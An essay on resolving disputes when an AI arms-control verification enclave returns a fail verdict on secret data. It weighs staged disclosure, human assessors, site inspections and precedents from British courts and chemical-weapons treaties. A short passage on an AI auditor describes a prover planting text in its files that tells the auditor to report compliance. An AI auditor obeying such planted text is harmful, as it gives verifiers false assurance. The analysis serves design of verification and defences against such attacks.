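# Resolving disputes after a failed verification verdict when the evidence must stay secret

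## What a fail verdict tells the two sides, and what it cannot

Verification lets each party to an arms control agreement find out whether the others are keeping to it. For nuclear weapons, this has largely meant counting big objects such as missiles and bombers. An agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) would have to cover what large computers have been calculating. Satellites cannot photograph those calculations, and the records that would show whether a party complied are among the most valuable secrets an AI developer has. One way around this is for the two sides to approve a program in advance and run it on the secret records inside a sealed computer that outputs only "pass" or "fail".

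A pass closes the matter until the next check, but a fail opens an awkward dispute. The accused cannot clear itself by showing its records, because the sealed computer was meant to keep them hidden. The accuser cannot tell from the verdict alone whether the cause was cheating or a malfunction.

### The parties, and what each is hiding

The usual terms come from cryptography. The prover is the party that holds the secret data and whose AI activity is under scrutiny. The verifier is the party that wants to know whether the prover complied, or a body acting for that party. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026), a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Naci Cankaya plans for the worst case on both sides. In that case, the prover is a government colluding with all its domestic companies and looking for a way to break the rules unnoticed.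 The verifier is a rival bloc of the same kind that is willing to use the check to steal.

The prover has several things worth stealing. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and whoever copies them has the model. The training code and data hold methods that competitors lack, and the records of a running service contain whatever its customers typed into it. The verifier can have secrets too, though Cankaya gives them little attention. If a rule forbids releasing any model that can help someone make a biological weapon, the test is a set of questions, and a prover who has seen them can train its model to fail exactly those. Cankaya makes a related point about the software that screens records for forbidden uses. A prover may learn to fool any single method, so the records should stay available for better software to search again later.

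An enclave is the sealed computing environment, guarded by or for both sides, in which the agreed program reads the secret data. It normally releases only the verdict, pass or fail, so the sides may doubt that the machine inside is running the agreed program. The standard commercial remedy is attestation, in which the chip uses a key built in by its maker to sign a statement about the code it has loaded. Cankaya does not rely on attestation, because this proof of which program ran is only as good as the chip's maker and supply chain, and rival states are unlikely to believe that a commercial vendor can resist a foreign government, let alone its own. By Cankaya's account, nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and failed with anything beyond extremely simple chips.

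Cankaya's enclave contains at least three small computer clusters with different hardware, software and suppliers. The prover trusts one, the verifier trusts another, and a third party trusts the last. All of them sit inside the prover's own data centre, cut off from every network, and secret data never leaves the building, even in encrypted form. Each cluster gets the same inputs, and the enclave releases nothing unless their answers agree. The enclave might fill three server racks.

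The last basic term is commitment. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. Nobody can work out the file from the string or find a second file that gives the same string. If the prover hands over the string today and the file next year, the verifier can confirm that it is the same file, but learns nothing about its contents in the meantime.

### One check from start to finish

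Cankaya's design separates collecting evidence, which happens continuously, from judging it. A simple device called a network tap sits on the cable that connects a group of AI servers to the outside world, and hashes all the traffic without interpreting it. The hashes leave over an optical fibre that splits in two, so that the prover and verifier receive and store the same strings. The prover recomputes each hash from its own copy of the traffic to check that the tap sends only hashes. The tap's messages omit the time of day, because a tap rigged to leak data could hide it in the last digits of a timestamp. The prover keeps the readable originals and writes a manifest, its own account of what the servers were doing and which hashes belong to which job.

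Judging happens later, on a random sample:

1. The verifier picks some of the stored hashes and sends them into the enclave over a one-way link.
2. The prover supplies the originals, the matching entries of the manifest, and the technical settings needed to run the job again.
3. Each party's computer checks the originals against the hashes and the manifest.
4. Each computer then has the job run again. This is replay. Fast commercial chips do the heavy arithmetic, but they never learn what answer the prover claimed, so a corrupted chip cannot simply copy it. A small and simple machine does the comparing.
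5. If the replay matches, the program asks whether the job was allowed: whether it was training or ordinary use, say, and whether the model was on the approved list.
6. The computers compare their results. If they agree, the result goes out to both sides at once.

Sampling keeps the number of checks manageable. If a share *p* of the prover's statements is false, the chance that *n* random checks miss every false one is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is one in a thousand, about 2,300 checks bring that chance down to 10 per cent, whether the data centre ran a million jobs or a billion. An agreement in full operation would still run thousands of checks every year, and some of them will go wrong.

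### Three ways for a check to break off

Cankaya lists three abnormal endings, and they differ a good deal in what they give the two sides to argue about.

In one, the prover cannot produce the committed data, or produces data that does not match the hash. Cankaya counts this as an outright failure by the prover, even if the cause was a broken disk. The prover is responsible for keeping good copies, and it could have checked each hash on the day the tap issued it, so it can hardly claim a year later that the tap got it wrong.

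In another ending, the data match the hash but the replay does not give the claimed result. Cankaya allows several explanations. The prover may have declared false settings, the equipment may have malfunctioned, or the job may not have been what the prover said it was. Honest replays can also differ slightly, because chips round numbers differently depending on the order in which they add them. This ending calls for an investigation.

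The remaining possibility is that the parties' computers disagree with each other, a risk of using several different machines to guard against a bug or trapdoor in any one of them. In that case nothing leaves the enclave, so there is no verdict to dispute, but the lack of one is also grounds for investigation.

An enclave that releases only pass or fail gives the same "fail" when data are missing, when the replay doesn't match, and when the data and replay are fine but the program finds a broken rule. Most people would picture the last case. Cankaya would allow a slightly more detailed result, which could point to the hashes of the suspicious data. The verifier would then know which record caused the problem, but not what it contained.

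### An invented case

Suppose two states agree to cap unreviewed training runs at 10^26 operations. An operation is a single addition or multiplication, and an unreviewed run is one that no joint panel has examined beforehand. The prover declares a run of 6 × 10^25 operations, 60% of the limit, and commits to its records. The program reads the records inside the enclave and returns a fail.

The case is simpler than anything Cankaya would recommend. A total count of operations says little about what a developer is up to, and Cankaya doubts that checking such totals would be enough to stop covert work. Training is also harder to watch than the everyday use of a finished model, because either the sealed perimeter must grow, possibly to the size of the whole cluster, or the taps must keep up with the far faster cables inside it. But a single number makes the dispute easy to follow. At least six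 things could lie behind this fail:

- The prover broke the rule. The run went past 10^26 operations and the declaration covers only part of it.
- The run was legal and the declaration was wrong. Somebody wrote down the wrong software version, and a replay that followed the written settings came out different.
- Hardware failed. A cosmic ray can flip a bit in a memory chip. If that happened during the original run, it left behind a result that no correct replay will reproduce.
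- The program has a bug. To push a true 6 × 10^25 over the cap it would have to overcount by two-thirds. That is far too much for rounding error, but a program that counted every operation twice would arrive at 1.2 × 10^26.
- The rule does not fit the case. Perhaps the prover started from a model that it had trained a year earlier with 5 × 10^25 operations. Is that one run of 1.1 × 10^26, which is illegal, or two legal ones? The program has to treat it one way or the other, and the negotiators may never have discussed it.
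- Somebody interfered. A prover might spoil a record that it would rather nobody replayed. A verifier has a motive as well, because if its own computer gives a wrong answer on purpose, the comparison breaks off, and the break can carry one bit of secret data out of the enclave. Cankaya therefore wants the parties to agree on how many such faults they will put up with before they become suspicious.

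A single corrupt or broken computer inside the enclave can only prevent a verdict, because its output will not match the others'. A false fail requires a fault in something all the computers share: the records, the declared settings, the program or the rule. This narrows the search a little, but it does not help the verifier much, because the verifier is not allowed to see the records or settings.

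### The attribution problem

Attribution means deciding whether a fail came from a violation, a mistake, a fault or a bug. Cankaya describes the difficulty from both ends.

Cheating becomes more attractive if anomalies are easy to excuse. Cankaya borrows a model of deterrence from the cryptographers Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell, in which a party that wants to stay undiscovered will not cheat as long as the chance of detection, times the penalty for getting caught, exceeds what it hopes to gain. If the chance is 90 per cent, the penalty 10 units and the gain 5, the expected penalty is 9 and cheating is not worthwhile. If the cheat can excuse half the fails by blaming the equipment, the expected penalty drops to 4.5 and cheating becomes worthwhile, although the detection system works as well as before.

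But if the verifier treats every anomaly as cheating, the agreement will soon collapse under false alarms, which are fail verdicts returned when the prover has complied. As a warning, Cankaya cites the overconfident assessment of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction, where governments escalated on ambiguous technical signs.

How much a fail should raise the verifier's suspicion depends on how likely cheating seemed beforehand, how often the check catches cheats, and how often honest provers fail it. The verdict itself contains none of this information. Suppose the verifier thought there was a 5 per cent chance of cheating, and the check catches 90 per cent of cheats. If 2 per cent of honest provers also fail, a fail raises the probability of cheating to about 70 per cent. If 10 per cent of honest provers fail, it raises the probability to only 32 per cent. Cankaya therefore wants the parties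 to test the system for its typical false alarms before they rely on it. Even a well-tested system would not bring everyone to the same view, because people can start with different estimates. At the 2 per cent rate, an official who started at even odds would be 98 per cent sure of cheating after a fail, while a colleague who started at 5 per cent would be about 70 per cent sure.

The prover, by contrast, has the readable records and helped to approve the program, so in the invented case it can rerun the whole check itself and look for the error. It could not do this if the check had used the verifier's secret test questions. It may find that an employee misreported something, or that the program counts something twice. But it cannot make anyone believe it, because a guilty prover would also blame a bug in the program, just as an innocent one would after a false alarm.

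Cankaya asks for a procedure, agreed in advance, that increases disclosure and investigation until it reliably ends in a finding of either technical error or malice. Those two categories seem too few. A careless declaration is the prover's fault but isn't malicious. And when the rule doesn't cover the case, as with the model trained in two stages, there may be nobody to blame and only the text of the agreement to fix.

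### Where matters stand

No AI agreement with a check of this kind is known to be in force. The United States and China, the obvious candidates, have been discussing something much more modest since September 2026, when US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that the two governments alert each other to serious AI incidents and presented this as a communication channel rather than a treaty (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). Later that month, they agreed to set up such a channel (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). The Washington summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*, 2026).

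Before the next meeting, in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said he also expected an exchange of good practice in testing advanced models before release (ChinaTechNews.com, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). At Shenzhen, President Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while President Xi called for AI to stay under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Bessent said afterwards that the two had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (Reuters, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how that will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). A promise in that form sets no measurable limit and names no records to examine, so a program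 could not check it.

The technical designs are further along than the diplomacy, but they too leave open how to investigate an abnormal result. In a draft, Cankaya follows the check through to its abnormal outcomes and says that two of them call for investigation. Cankaya sets aside what "investigation" means as a partly political question, and instead asks readers which procedure could borrow from the verification of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and still suit AI.

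There are four main ways to handle a disputed fail verdict. The prover can reveal more, in steps both sides agreed on beforehand, and stop once the doubt is gone. The verifier can send inspectors to the site at short notice. The two sides can search the program for faults before either accuses the other. Or they can write into the agreement how much apparent non-compliance they will accept before calling it a violation.

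## The case for revealing more in agreed steps

The obvious response to a failed verdict is to ask the prover for more information. The prover would look guilty if it stayed silent, but handing over everything would expose its secrets. Cankaya wants the parties to agree beforehand on a procedure in which the prover reveals a little at a time until the cause of the failure is clear.

When the steps are agreed matters as much as what they are. After a fail, any request from the verifier looks like spying, and any refusal by the prover looks like guilt. If two states that check each other agree on the steps before then, neither knows which of them will have to defend itself first. Since the same steps will bind both, each has a reason to make them searching enough to expose the other's cheating but discreet enough to accept itself. Each can also work out what the most intrusive step would expose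 and, if that is too much, decline to sign during the negotiations rather than discover the problem in a crisis.

The parties can't undo a disclosure, so the steps that reveal least should come first. If most failed verdicts have ordinary causes, most disputes will end during those early steps.

### From a question to a person

The fullest list of steps comes from Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. They set out what a verifier might do about a finding that is suspicious but inconclusive, from mild to severe. Four of their options involve disclosure:

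1. The verifier asks for clarification, and the prover explains.
2. The verifier checks the suspicious area more closely, for example by sampling a larger share of the work done there. This would cost too much to do everywhere all the time.
3. With the prover's cooperation, the program releases more than its usual pass or fail.
4. More people look at what the prover has declared. The prover's own employees go first, since they may already have access through a whistleblower scheme. At the far end the verifier reads the prover's code directly, which Baker and colleagues acknowledge would break confidentiality.

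Baker and colleagues also list pauses and partial penalties, which concern what happens to the prover rather than what it reveals. They present everything on the list as options and do not say how long each step should take or what answer would end it. An agreement would need to specify both.

Closer checking is probably the easiest step for a prover to accept, because it only produces more pass-or-fail results. It can also catch rare falsification. If the prover has falsified one record in every hundred, a thousand extra random checks should find about ten of them, and the chance of finding none is about 1 in 23,000. Baker and colleagues add that the burden of a focused investigation gives the prover a reason to do its part carefully to avoid another.

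### What a fuller answer could contain

The smallest improvement on a bare fail would be to reveal whether records were missing, the replay did not match, or the program detected a rule violation. The program could then identify which rule was broken, if there are several, and list the hashes of the suspect records, as Cankaya suggests.

A more ambitious version lets the verifier ask questions. *Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) describes a system in which an AI model inside a sealed computer can open and search the prover's files. The verifier sends the model questions, and a filter blocks any reply except "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". The last two are especially useful for a disputed fail, because a program limited to pass or fail has to report a crash or a borderline case as one or the other.

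Without a limit on questions, a verifier could extract a secret key one digit at a time, with questions such as whether the first digit is a 1. Rowstron therefore limits each session to about 40 questions. Each question has four possible answers, so each answer reveals at most two bits and a session reveals at most about 80. That is far too little to copy a model, but it might be enough to reveal a short secret.

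Rowstron's auditor also writes a full account of its reasoning and encrypts it so that only the prover can open it. Both sides keep a copy. If the dispute reaches a later disclosure step, the prover can unlock this account. Because it dates from the original check, nobody can claim it was made up afterwards.

Rowstron tried the system on the published code of 21 computer science papers, treating the code as if it were private. Two of the questions asked whether the code matched the paper and whether it had produced the paper's results. When Rowstron swapped in the wrong papers at random, the system answered no to both every time. The other three questions were only about the code, such as whether it was of production quality, so the swap should not have affected them. Yet 18 of those 63 answers changed, which is 29 per cent, although Rowstron reports under 20 per cent. The changed answers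 seem to have been the borderline ones. A verifier with 40 questions would therefore do better to ask about facts, such as whether a run started from an earlier model, than about matters of judgement.

The experiment was also an easier test than a dispute between states would be. Rowstron simulated the sealed computer on an ordinary machine and sent the files to a commercial model outside it. A prover could plant text in its files that instructs the AI to report compliance, and Rowstron concedes that the system cannot keep such text out. The system instead relies on the prover having committed to every file beforehand, so the planted text stays on record and could be discovered later. That might deter a company that fears a lawsuit, but a government has less to fear from the courts. The design also relies on a chip maker's attestation. Cankaya's enclave does not, and it could run a similar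 auditor. Cankaya already has AI inspectors in mind for it.

### Human assessors

Some questions may be impossible to answer with any program that the parties approved in advance. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues propose using human assessors for these questions, who would see secret data inside the enclave and report only their judgement. They expect the verifier to trust a person with all the software tools somewhat more than the tools alone, but the prover would worry more, because people remember what they see.

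The assessors would work in a neutral data centre under the control of a third country or an international institution. The prover and the verifier would both inspect its hardware, monitor its staff and guard it, and in normal operation nothing would go in or out unless both agreed. The prover would approve what each assessor may see. After studying the data, the assessor would send both sides one bit per judgement, either compliant or not. Harack and colleagues leave open how to send the bit, but one of their suggestions is a flag that observers could watch from far outside the building.

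A neutral site, unlike Cankaya's enclave, requires secret data to leave the prover's building. A prover might accept that for a few pages of settings but refuse it for a model's weights.

Assessors will still know what they saw after their work ends, so Harack and colleagues suggest controls that depend on how sensitive that information was. A moderate version would ban assessors from working for any state or leading AI company for some years. An extreme version would have them live and work for years at isolated sites that the prover has checked. Harack and colleagues doubt that the extreme version could work in most situations, and would reserve it for a dispute that might otherwise destroy an important agreement. To make the isolation more bearable, assessors could handle the most sensitive material early in their term and low-stakes material afterwards, which would give them useful work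 while they could not travel.

Harack and colleagues also doubt that assessors would always add much. A training dataset or a large model can range from gigabytes to petabytes, and a person may find nothing in it that the tools missed. People can contribute more when they examine something small, such as a plan for how a model will be used.

### The invented case, step by step

The hypothetical failed verdict had six possible causes: a violation, a wrong declaration, a hardware fault, a bug, a rule that does not fit the case, and interference. Revealing more in agreed steps would deal with some of these better than others.

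Clarification could resolve a failure caused by a wrong declaration. The prover reruns the check on its own copy of the records and finds, for example, that an engineer wrote down the wrong software version. The verifier doesn't have to trust this explanation, because the commitments fixed the original records and the enclave can replay the job with the corrected settings. If everything now matches and the total is below the cap, the case is closed.

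Closer checking distinguishes widespread problems from local ones. A wrong setting is likely to spoil replays throughout the run, while a flipped bit spoils one stretch and the stretches on either side replay correctly. A single record that the prover has spoiled on purpose looks much the same as a flipped bit. Baker and colleagues describe hardware errors as very rare, so several isolated failures in one run would be hard to attribute to chance, but a single failure could be either accidental or deliberate.

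Having the program release its total, rounded to two digits, could help a good deal here. A total of 1.2 × 10^26 is exactly double the declared 6 × 10^25, which suggests that the program counts every operation twice. A total of 1.1 × 10^26 equals the declared run plus the 5 × 10^25 that went into the earlier model, so the dispute is probably about the rule. Neither innocent explanation fits a total of 1.7 × 10^26. A cheating prover could reach 1.2 × 10^26 by luck, or deliberately if it knew of the bug, so the parties would still have to test the program on a job whose true total they both know. But an honest prover reveals almost nothing by releasing the total, because it has already declared most of what the number includes.

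The assessors would get whatever remained. They could read the maintenance logs around an unreadable record and judge whether a memory module had been failing for weeks or someone had deleted a file just before the check. They could also confirm that the run started from last year's model. But they could not decide from any amount of data whether that counts as one run or two, because the answer depends on what the agreement means.

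### Secret evidence in British courts

The British government has been in much the same position as the prover. People sued it over the conduct of its intelligence agencies, and it could not always defend itself without revealing secrets. The existing rules could keep secret documents out of a case, but then neither side could rely on those documents, and the government said it had to settle claims regardless of their merits. Since the Justice and Security Act 2013, a judge in a civil case can hear such evidence in a closed session without the other party, while a special advocate represents that party's interests. As the Omagh Bombing Inquiry's *Ruling on the Applications for the Appointment of Special Advocates* explains, special advocates generally face restrictions on talking to the party or its lawyers once they have seen the secret evidence.

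Sir Duncan Ouseley, a former judge, reviewed the procedure's first five years in the Ministry of Justice's *Independent report on the operation of closed material procedure* (2022). He concluded that almost all the cases in which judges allowed the procedure would otherwise have stopped or settled because important evidence was missing. The procedure also helped an opponent of the government. The Campaign Against Arms Trade, which was challenging arms sales to Saudi Arabia, won in the Court of Appeal thanks to closed material.

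None of the damages claims on Ouseley's list went to a full trial with the government defending. More claims settled than anyone had expected, and they tended to settle after the arguments over disclosure but before the government had to make anything public. The special advocates saw this as evidence that the Act had not achieved its purpose. Ouseley disagreed, and thought it highly likely that the parties were settling on a sounder basis because more of the evidence could be considered. If Ouseley is right, assessors might help resolve some disputes before they report anything, by showing a prover with a weak case that it should settle.

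The procedure is slow, however. The Ministry of Justice's *Report on the use of closed material procedure* (2026) lists a Northern Irish case in which the police applied to use it in January 2016 and the closed judgment came in April 2025. Secrecy may not have caused all of that delay, but the parties to an AI agreement could not wait nine years to learn whether a training run was legal.

The special advocates' main practical complaint is a lack of support. In April 2024, 25 of them, most of those in practice, told the government that they would take no new appointments, according to the UK Human Rights Blog's *Secret Justice* (2024). Their pay rates had not changed since 2001. The government then rejected four of Ouseley's 20 recommendations, including one that would have let special advocates attend settlement talks (UK Human Rights Blog, July 2024).

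The courts also have to decide how much an excluded party should learn. Solicitors Journal's *Ansari v Chief Constable of North Wales Police* describes a stricter standard, under which the party must receive enough of a summary to disprove the allegations, and a looser one, under which it receives only what would not damage national security. The parties to an AI agreement have a similar choice about when to stop revealing more. Continuing until the doubt has gone may require the prover to give up something valuable, but stopping as soon as disclosure would do harm means some disputes will never be resolved.

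In January 2026, government staff entered a special advocate's office and took secret papers from her safe. Matrix Chambers' *Judgment on Government Legal Department Removal of Sensitive Material from Special Advocate* reports that she had received the papers in one case and used them in another, and that lawyers at the intelligence agency MI6 gave the instruction to retrieve them. The judge found no basis for suggesting that she had acted improperly. He ruled that, with narrow exceptions, special advocates may use closed documents only in the case for which they received them. But he did not bar them from using what they know from one case to spot that the government is withholding evidence in another. If the government objects, they should ask the court's permission.

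The court set rules for what people may do with what they remember, rather than trying to make them forget it. This works because a judge has authority over both the advocate and the government, but two rival states have no such judge. The case also shows why it matters who employs the support staff. According to the High Court's *Al-Libi v Home Office* (2026), special advocates depend on an office that is meant to act independently but consists of government lawyers. The judge criticised that office's conduct too. Assessors whose assistants worked for the prover would be in a similarly weak position.

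### Reading Huawei's code

Britain has also let specialists examine a foreign company's secret code. The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre in Banbury studied the Chinese firm's equipment for British telephone networks. A Huawei subsidiary owned the centre, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board Annual Report* (2021), but auditors from Ernst & Young found no major concern about its independence from Huawei's headquarters, according to Digital Watch's *UK Huawei Oversight Board issues annual report*.

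In 2018 alone, the centre reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to British operators, according to IT World Canada. It also helped with attribution. The journalists Li and Soo reported in 2019 that the centre's oversight board had ruled out interference by the Chinese state as the cause of the defects. Skadden's *UK Government Issues Report on Huawei* (2019) says more cautiously that the board did not believe such interference was the cause. In both accounts, people with access to secret code had made the kind of judgement that a fail calls for, and had blamed bad engineering rather than malice.

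Even so, the board would give only "limited assurance" that Britain could manage the risks. One problem was that the centre could not routinely show that the software running in the networks came from the source code it held. Capacity Media's *UK security report identifies Huawei shortcomings in network systems* reports that, to fix this, the government wanted the centre to build each program from the source itself and compare the result with the installed version. An AI agreement of Cankaya's type would start from a better position, because the commitments record what passed through the machines and the replay tests whether the declared software could have produced it.

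The comparison is weaker in other ways. Huawei had a commercial reason to open up because it wanted British customers, but an accused state may have no comparable incentive. The centre also examined Huawei's products year after year, whereas assessors who arrive after a failed verdict would be seeing the developer's systems for the first time. A permanent team would be quicker and harder to fool, but it would also learn more secrets.

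### Memory, vetoes and provoked fails

Assessors will remember secrets they have seen, even if they are banned from certain jobs afterwards. Nobody can memorise a model's weights, but a valuable training trick may fit into a sentence. Assessors should therefore see logs, dates and settings rather than code whenever these are enough to answer the question. The prover's own employees already know the secrets, but the verifier has little reason to believe them. Rowstron's AI auditor keeps nothing after the session, though planted instructions that a person would notice might fool it. The parties could use both an AI and a human assessor, with the AI reading most of the records and the assessor seeing only the few lines that support its answer.

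The prover's veto looks like a worse problem, because a guilty prover can refuse every step that might expose it. Baker and colleagues point out that an agreement can make refusal itself a breach, and that in nuclear non-proliferation a refusal to cooperate can count as a sign of a violation. The strength of that sign depends on how much the step would burden an innocent prover. Suppose a verifier is 70 per cent sure of cheating after a fail. If guilty provers refuse the next step four times in five and innocent ones once in five, a refusal raises the verifier's confidence to about 90 per cent. If the step is so intrusive that innocent provers refuse three times in five, it rises to only 76 per cent. This is another reason to start with the least intrusive steps, such as extra sampling, which an innocent prover has very little reason to refuse.

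The prover can also exercise part of its veto before any dispute begins, by approving a list of possible assessors. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), provides for similar standing lists of inspectors and requires any inspection team to be acceptable to both the accuser and the accused. In Britain the excluded party almost always chooses its special advocate, and an AI agreement could likewise let the verifier pick any assessor on the approved list. The prover would still control what the assessor sees. One compromise would require the prover to demonstrate a fact but let it choose how.

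Finally, a verifier might provoke fails to collect disclosures. It cannot use its own computer to forge a fail, but it can block a verdict by making that computer disagree, which is why Cankaya wants a limit on such faults. A disagreement should also lead to an examination of the computers rather than of the prover's records, so that the verifier gains nothing further from causing one. A verifier that has noticed a flaw in the approved program might instead pick the jobs most likely to trigger it. Random sampling that neither side controls would prevent this.

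The parties could also cap the total disclosure in a year, much as Rowstron caps the questions in a session. But the cap must not count disputes that the prover caused, or a prover could use it up with harmless errors early in the year and then cheat.

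## The case for inspecting the site on demand

Every step described so far draws on the prover's secret records, even if only one bit at a time. A site inspection can avoid those records. Inspectors can count the chips in a building or trace a cable to its end without knowing what the chips were calculating, and the prover can switch off every screen before the visit. Physical evidence is also harder to fake. A guilty prover can write a false settings file in a minute, but hiding several thousand chips takes lorries and another building with a large power supply.

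A challenge inspection is an on-site inspection that one party can demand at short notice when it suspects a violation. Treaties on chemical weapons and nuclear tests provide for such inspections, and at least one draft AI treaty copies the idea.

### What inspectors could find in a data centre

Inspecting a data centre requires no new technology. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of ways to check on AI hardware, rates physical inspection as usable today, although it is labour-intensive and cannot monitor a site continuously. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that inspectors could start counting chips and checking their identifiers within a year, and that joint monitoring of fences and gates to catch chips entering or leaving could start within two years.

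A count is useful only if there is a declared number to compare it with. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would require each party to register the location, type and number of its AI chips, their serial numbers where available, and the connections between them. Each party would also have to update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips.

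Inspectors could also check the physical conditions on which Cankaya's design depends. A network tap can only hash the traffic that passes through it, so servers with a second cable to the outside could do work that leaves no record. Inspectors could look for such a cable or a hidden radio link, and check that the seals on the tap and the enclave are intact and that the servers match the prover's description.

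Inspectors could not tell what a computation was for. A chip being used in an illegal training run looks much like one answering customers' questions, and reading its memory would expose the model's weights. More thorough methods have been proposed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a four-level scheme for auditing AI, in which the top level adds destructive tests of sample chips and monitoring designed to catch active deception. The scheme's designers say this level is not yet feasible.

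Even a simple count of the chips could help a good deal in the invented case, where the prover declared a run of 6 × 10^25 operations under a cap of 10^26. Suppose it also declared that the run used 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 70 days. The draft treaty calculates that 16 such chips, working at half their top speed, need 7.3 days for 10^22 operations. At that speed, 10,000 chips would perform 6 × 10^25 operations in 70 days, as declared. To pass the cap in the same time, they would have to work at more than 80 per cent of top speed, and the draft treaty describes even 50 per cent as optimistic.

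If the inspectors find 10,000 chips, and the electricity meters show 70 days of heavy use, the run was probably legal and the fault lies in the program or the records. If they find 20,000, the total of 1.2 × 10^26 no longer seems to be the result of the program counting everything twice. But the inspectors see the site only on the day they visit. They would need the register and the meter readings to work out what was there during the run, and they would learn nothing about chips at another site.

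Inspection would help with some of the other possible causes more than others. Inspectors could remove a suspect memory module and test it, which would give better evidence of a hardware fault than a maintenance log. A broken seal would point to interference. Inspectors could do little about a wrong declaration, and nothing about a rule that does not fit the case.

### The chemical weapons procedure

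The most detailed rules for demanding an inspection are in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997 and has 193 members. Its article *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* allows any member to demand an inspection of any place on another member's territory or under its control. The accuser must state its suspicion and supply the information behind it, and the accused must let the inspectors come.

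Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, members should first try to resolve doubts between themselves "whenever possible", and a state asked for an explanation has ten days to give one. According to Greengarden's *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020), China, Iran and Russia have argued that the accuser must exhaust these talks before it can demand an inspection. The European Union reads the call for talks as advice, and the wording supports this reading because the sentence begins by preserving the right to an inspection.

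An executive council of 41 members then has 12 hours to stop the inspection. It can do so only if three-quarters of all its members, or 31, consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Otherwise the inspection goes ahead. Neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in the decision.

The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* sets the timetable. No inspector may be a national of either side. The clock runs from the team's arrival at an agreed point of entry, usually an airport:

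1. At least 12 hours before arrival, the host learns which site the team wants to see.
2. Within 12 hours after arrival, the host starts recording every vehicle that leaves the site.
3. Within 24 hours, the host accepts the boundary that the accuser drew around the site or proposes another.
4. Within 36 hours, the host brings the team to the boundary. The inspectors can now watch the exits themselves and take samples in a strip up to 50 metres wide around the outside.
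5. If the two sides still disagree about the boundary 72 hours later, the host's version stands.
6. Within 108 hours, the host gives the team access to the site.
7. The inspection lasts at most 84 hours, unless the host agrees to extend it.

A host can take up to five days between learning of the visit and letting inspectors onto the site. Greengarden predicts that a hostile host will spend some of that time arguing for a narrower boundary, even though the rules require the host's boundary to contain the whole of the accuser's. The rules do less to prevent a host from proposing a boundary so wide that the inspectors start far from the suspicious building and have many more places to search, a tactic Greengarden also describes.

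Once inside, the inspectors work under managed access, a set of rules that lets the host protect unrelated secrets. The host can remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit chemical analysis to testing for the presence of banned substances or their traces. It can also let the inspectors pick some rooms at random instead of showing them all. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that anything it covers is unrelated to the suspicion, for instance by lifting part of the cover. The final report records how much access the host gave.

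Several countries have tested on-demand inspections at their own sites. *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002) reports that British officials ran trials at government facilities and concluded that no building is so sensitive that a host can't offer some form of access. They also found that inspectors became suspicious of hosts who seemed too helpful.

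The comparison with AI holds quite well for the chemical analysis. An instrument that reports only whether a listed substance is present does much the same job as an enclave that reports only pass or fail. The comparison fails for the computers, which a chemical plant can log off because they have little to do with whether it makes nerve gas. In a data centre, the suspected violation took place on the computers, so a host that covered them all would leave inspectors very little to inspect. An AI agreement would have to let inspectors see the hardware and send questions about its contents back to the enclave.

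### The test-ban procedure

Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, an inspection goes ahead only if at least 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's council approve it, so 22 members can block an inspection by abstaining. The council must decide within 96 hours of the request.

Once the council approves an inspection under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, inspectors can do much more than they can under the Chemical Weapons Convention. They can stay for 60 days, ask for another 70, and drill into the ground if a majority of the council agrees. The slower pace suits nuclear explosions, because their traces stay in the rock for weeks and the host can't remove them. An AI agreement would need faster inspections than either treaty provides, because a prover can unplug an illegal cable in seconds.

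### Why nobody has asked

Neither procedure has produced an inspection. The test-ban treaty has not entered into force, because some of the countries that must ratify it have not done so. The chemical weapons procedure has been available since 1997, but no member had used it by 2021, and no later request is known.

By 2002, as Tucker notes, the United States had repeatedly accused Iran of violating the convention, and Cuba had accused the United States over its base at Guantánamo Bay, but neither accuser demanded an inspection.

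Tucker and Greengarden offer several explanations. An accuser has to supply the information behind its suspicion, which may expose its spies. The accused may retaliate by demanding to inspect the accuser. If the inspectors find nothing, a guilty state can present the result as proof of innocence. And if the accused refuses to let them in, everyone learns that the procedure doesn't work.

John Bolton, then the American official responsible for arms control, gave a more favorable explanation. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. May Request Chemical Weapons Convention Inspections* reports his claim that the United States had made "effective use" of private consultations and had made several visits at other states' invitation to resolve its doubts. On this view, the formal procedure can help without being used, because a state that could face a compulsory inspection has a reason to offer a voluntary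 one. The public record doesn't show how often that happened.

Syria is harder to explain charitably. In April 2018, after a chlorine attack on the town of Douma, the United States, France and Britain bombed three Syrian sites without first demanding an inspection of any of them. Inspectors had already visited one of the sites, a research centre at Barzah, twice under a separate order from the convention's council. They had reported nothing suspicious, but this did not reassure the governments that bombed it. Greengarden points out that Syria learned of the first visit on 19 January 2017, postponed it on security grounds, and admitted the team on 25 February. Five weeks is ample time to move gas cylinders, and the inspectors did not see every part of the site.

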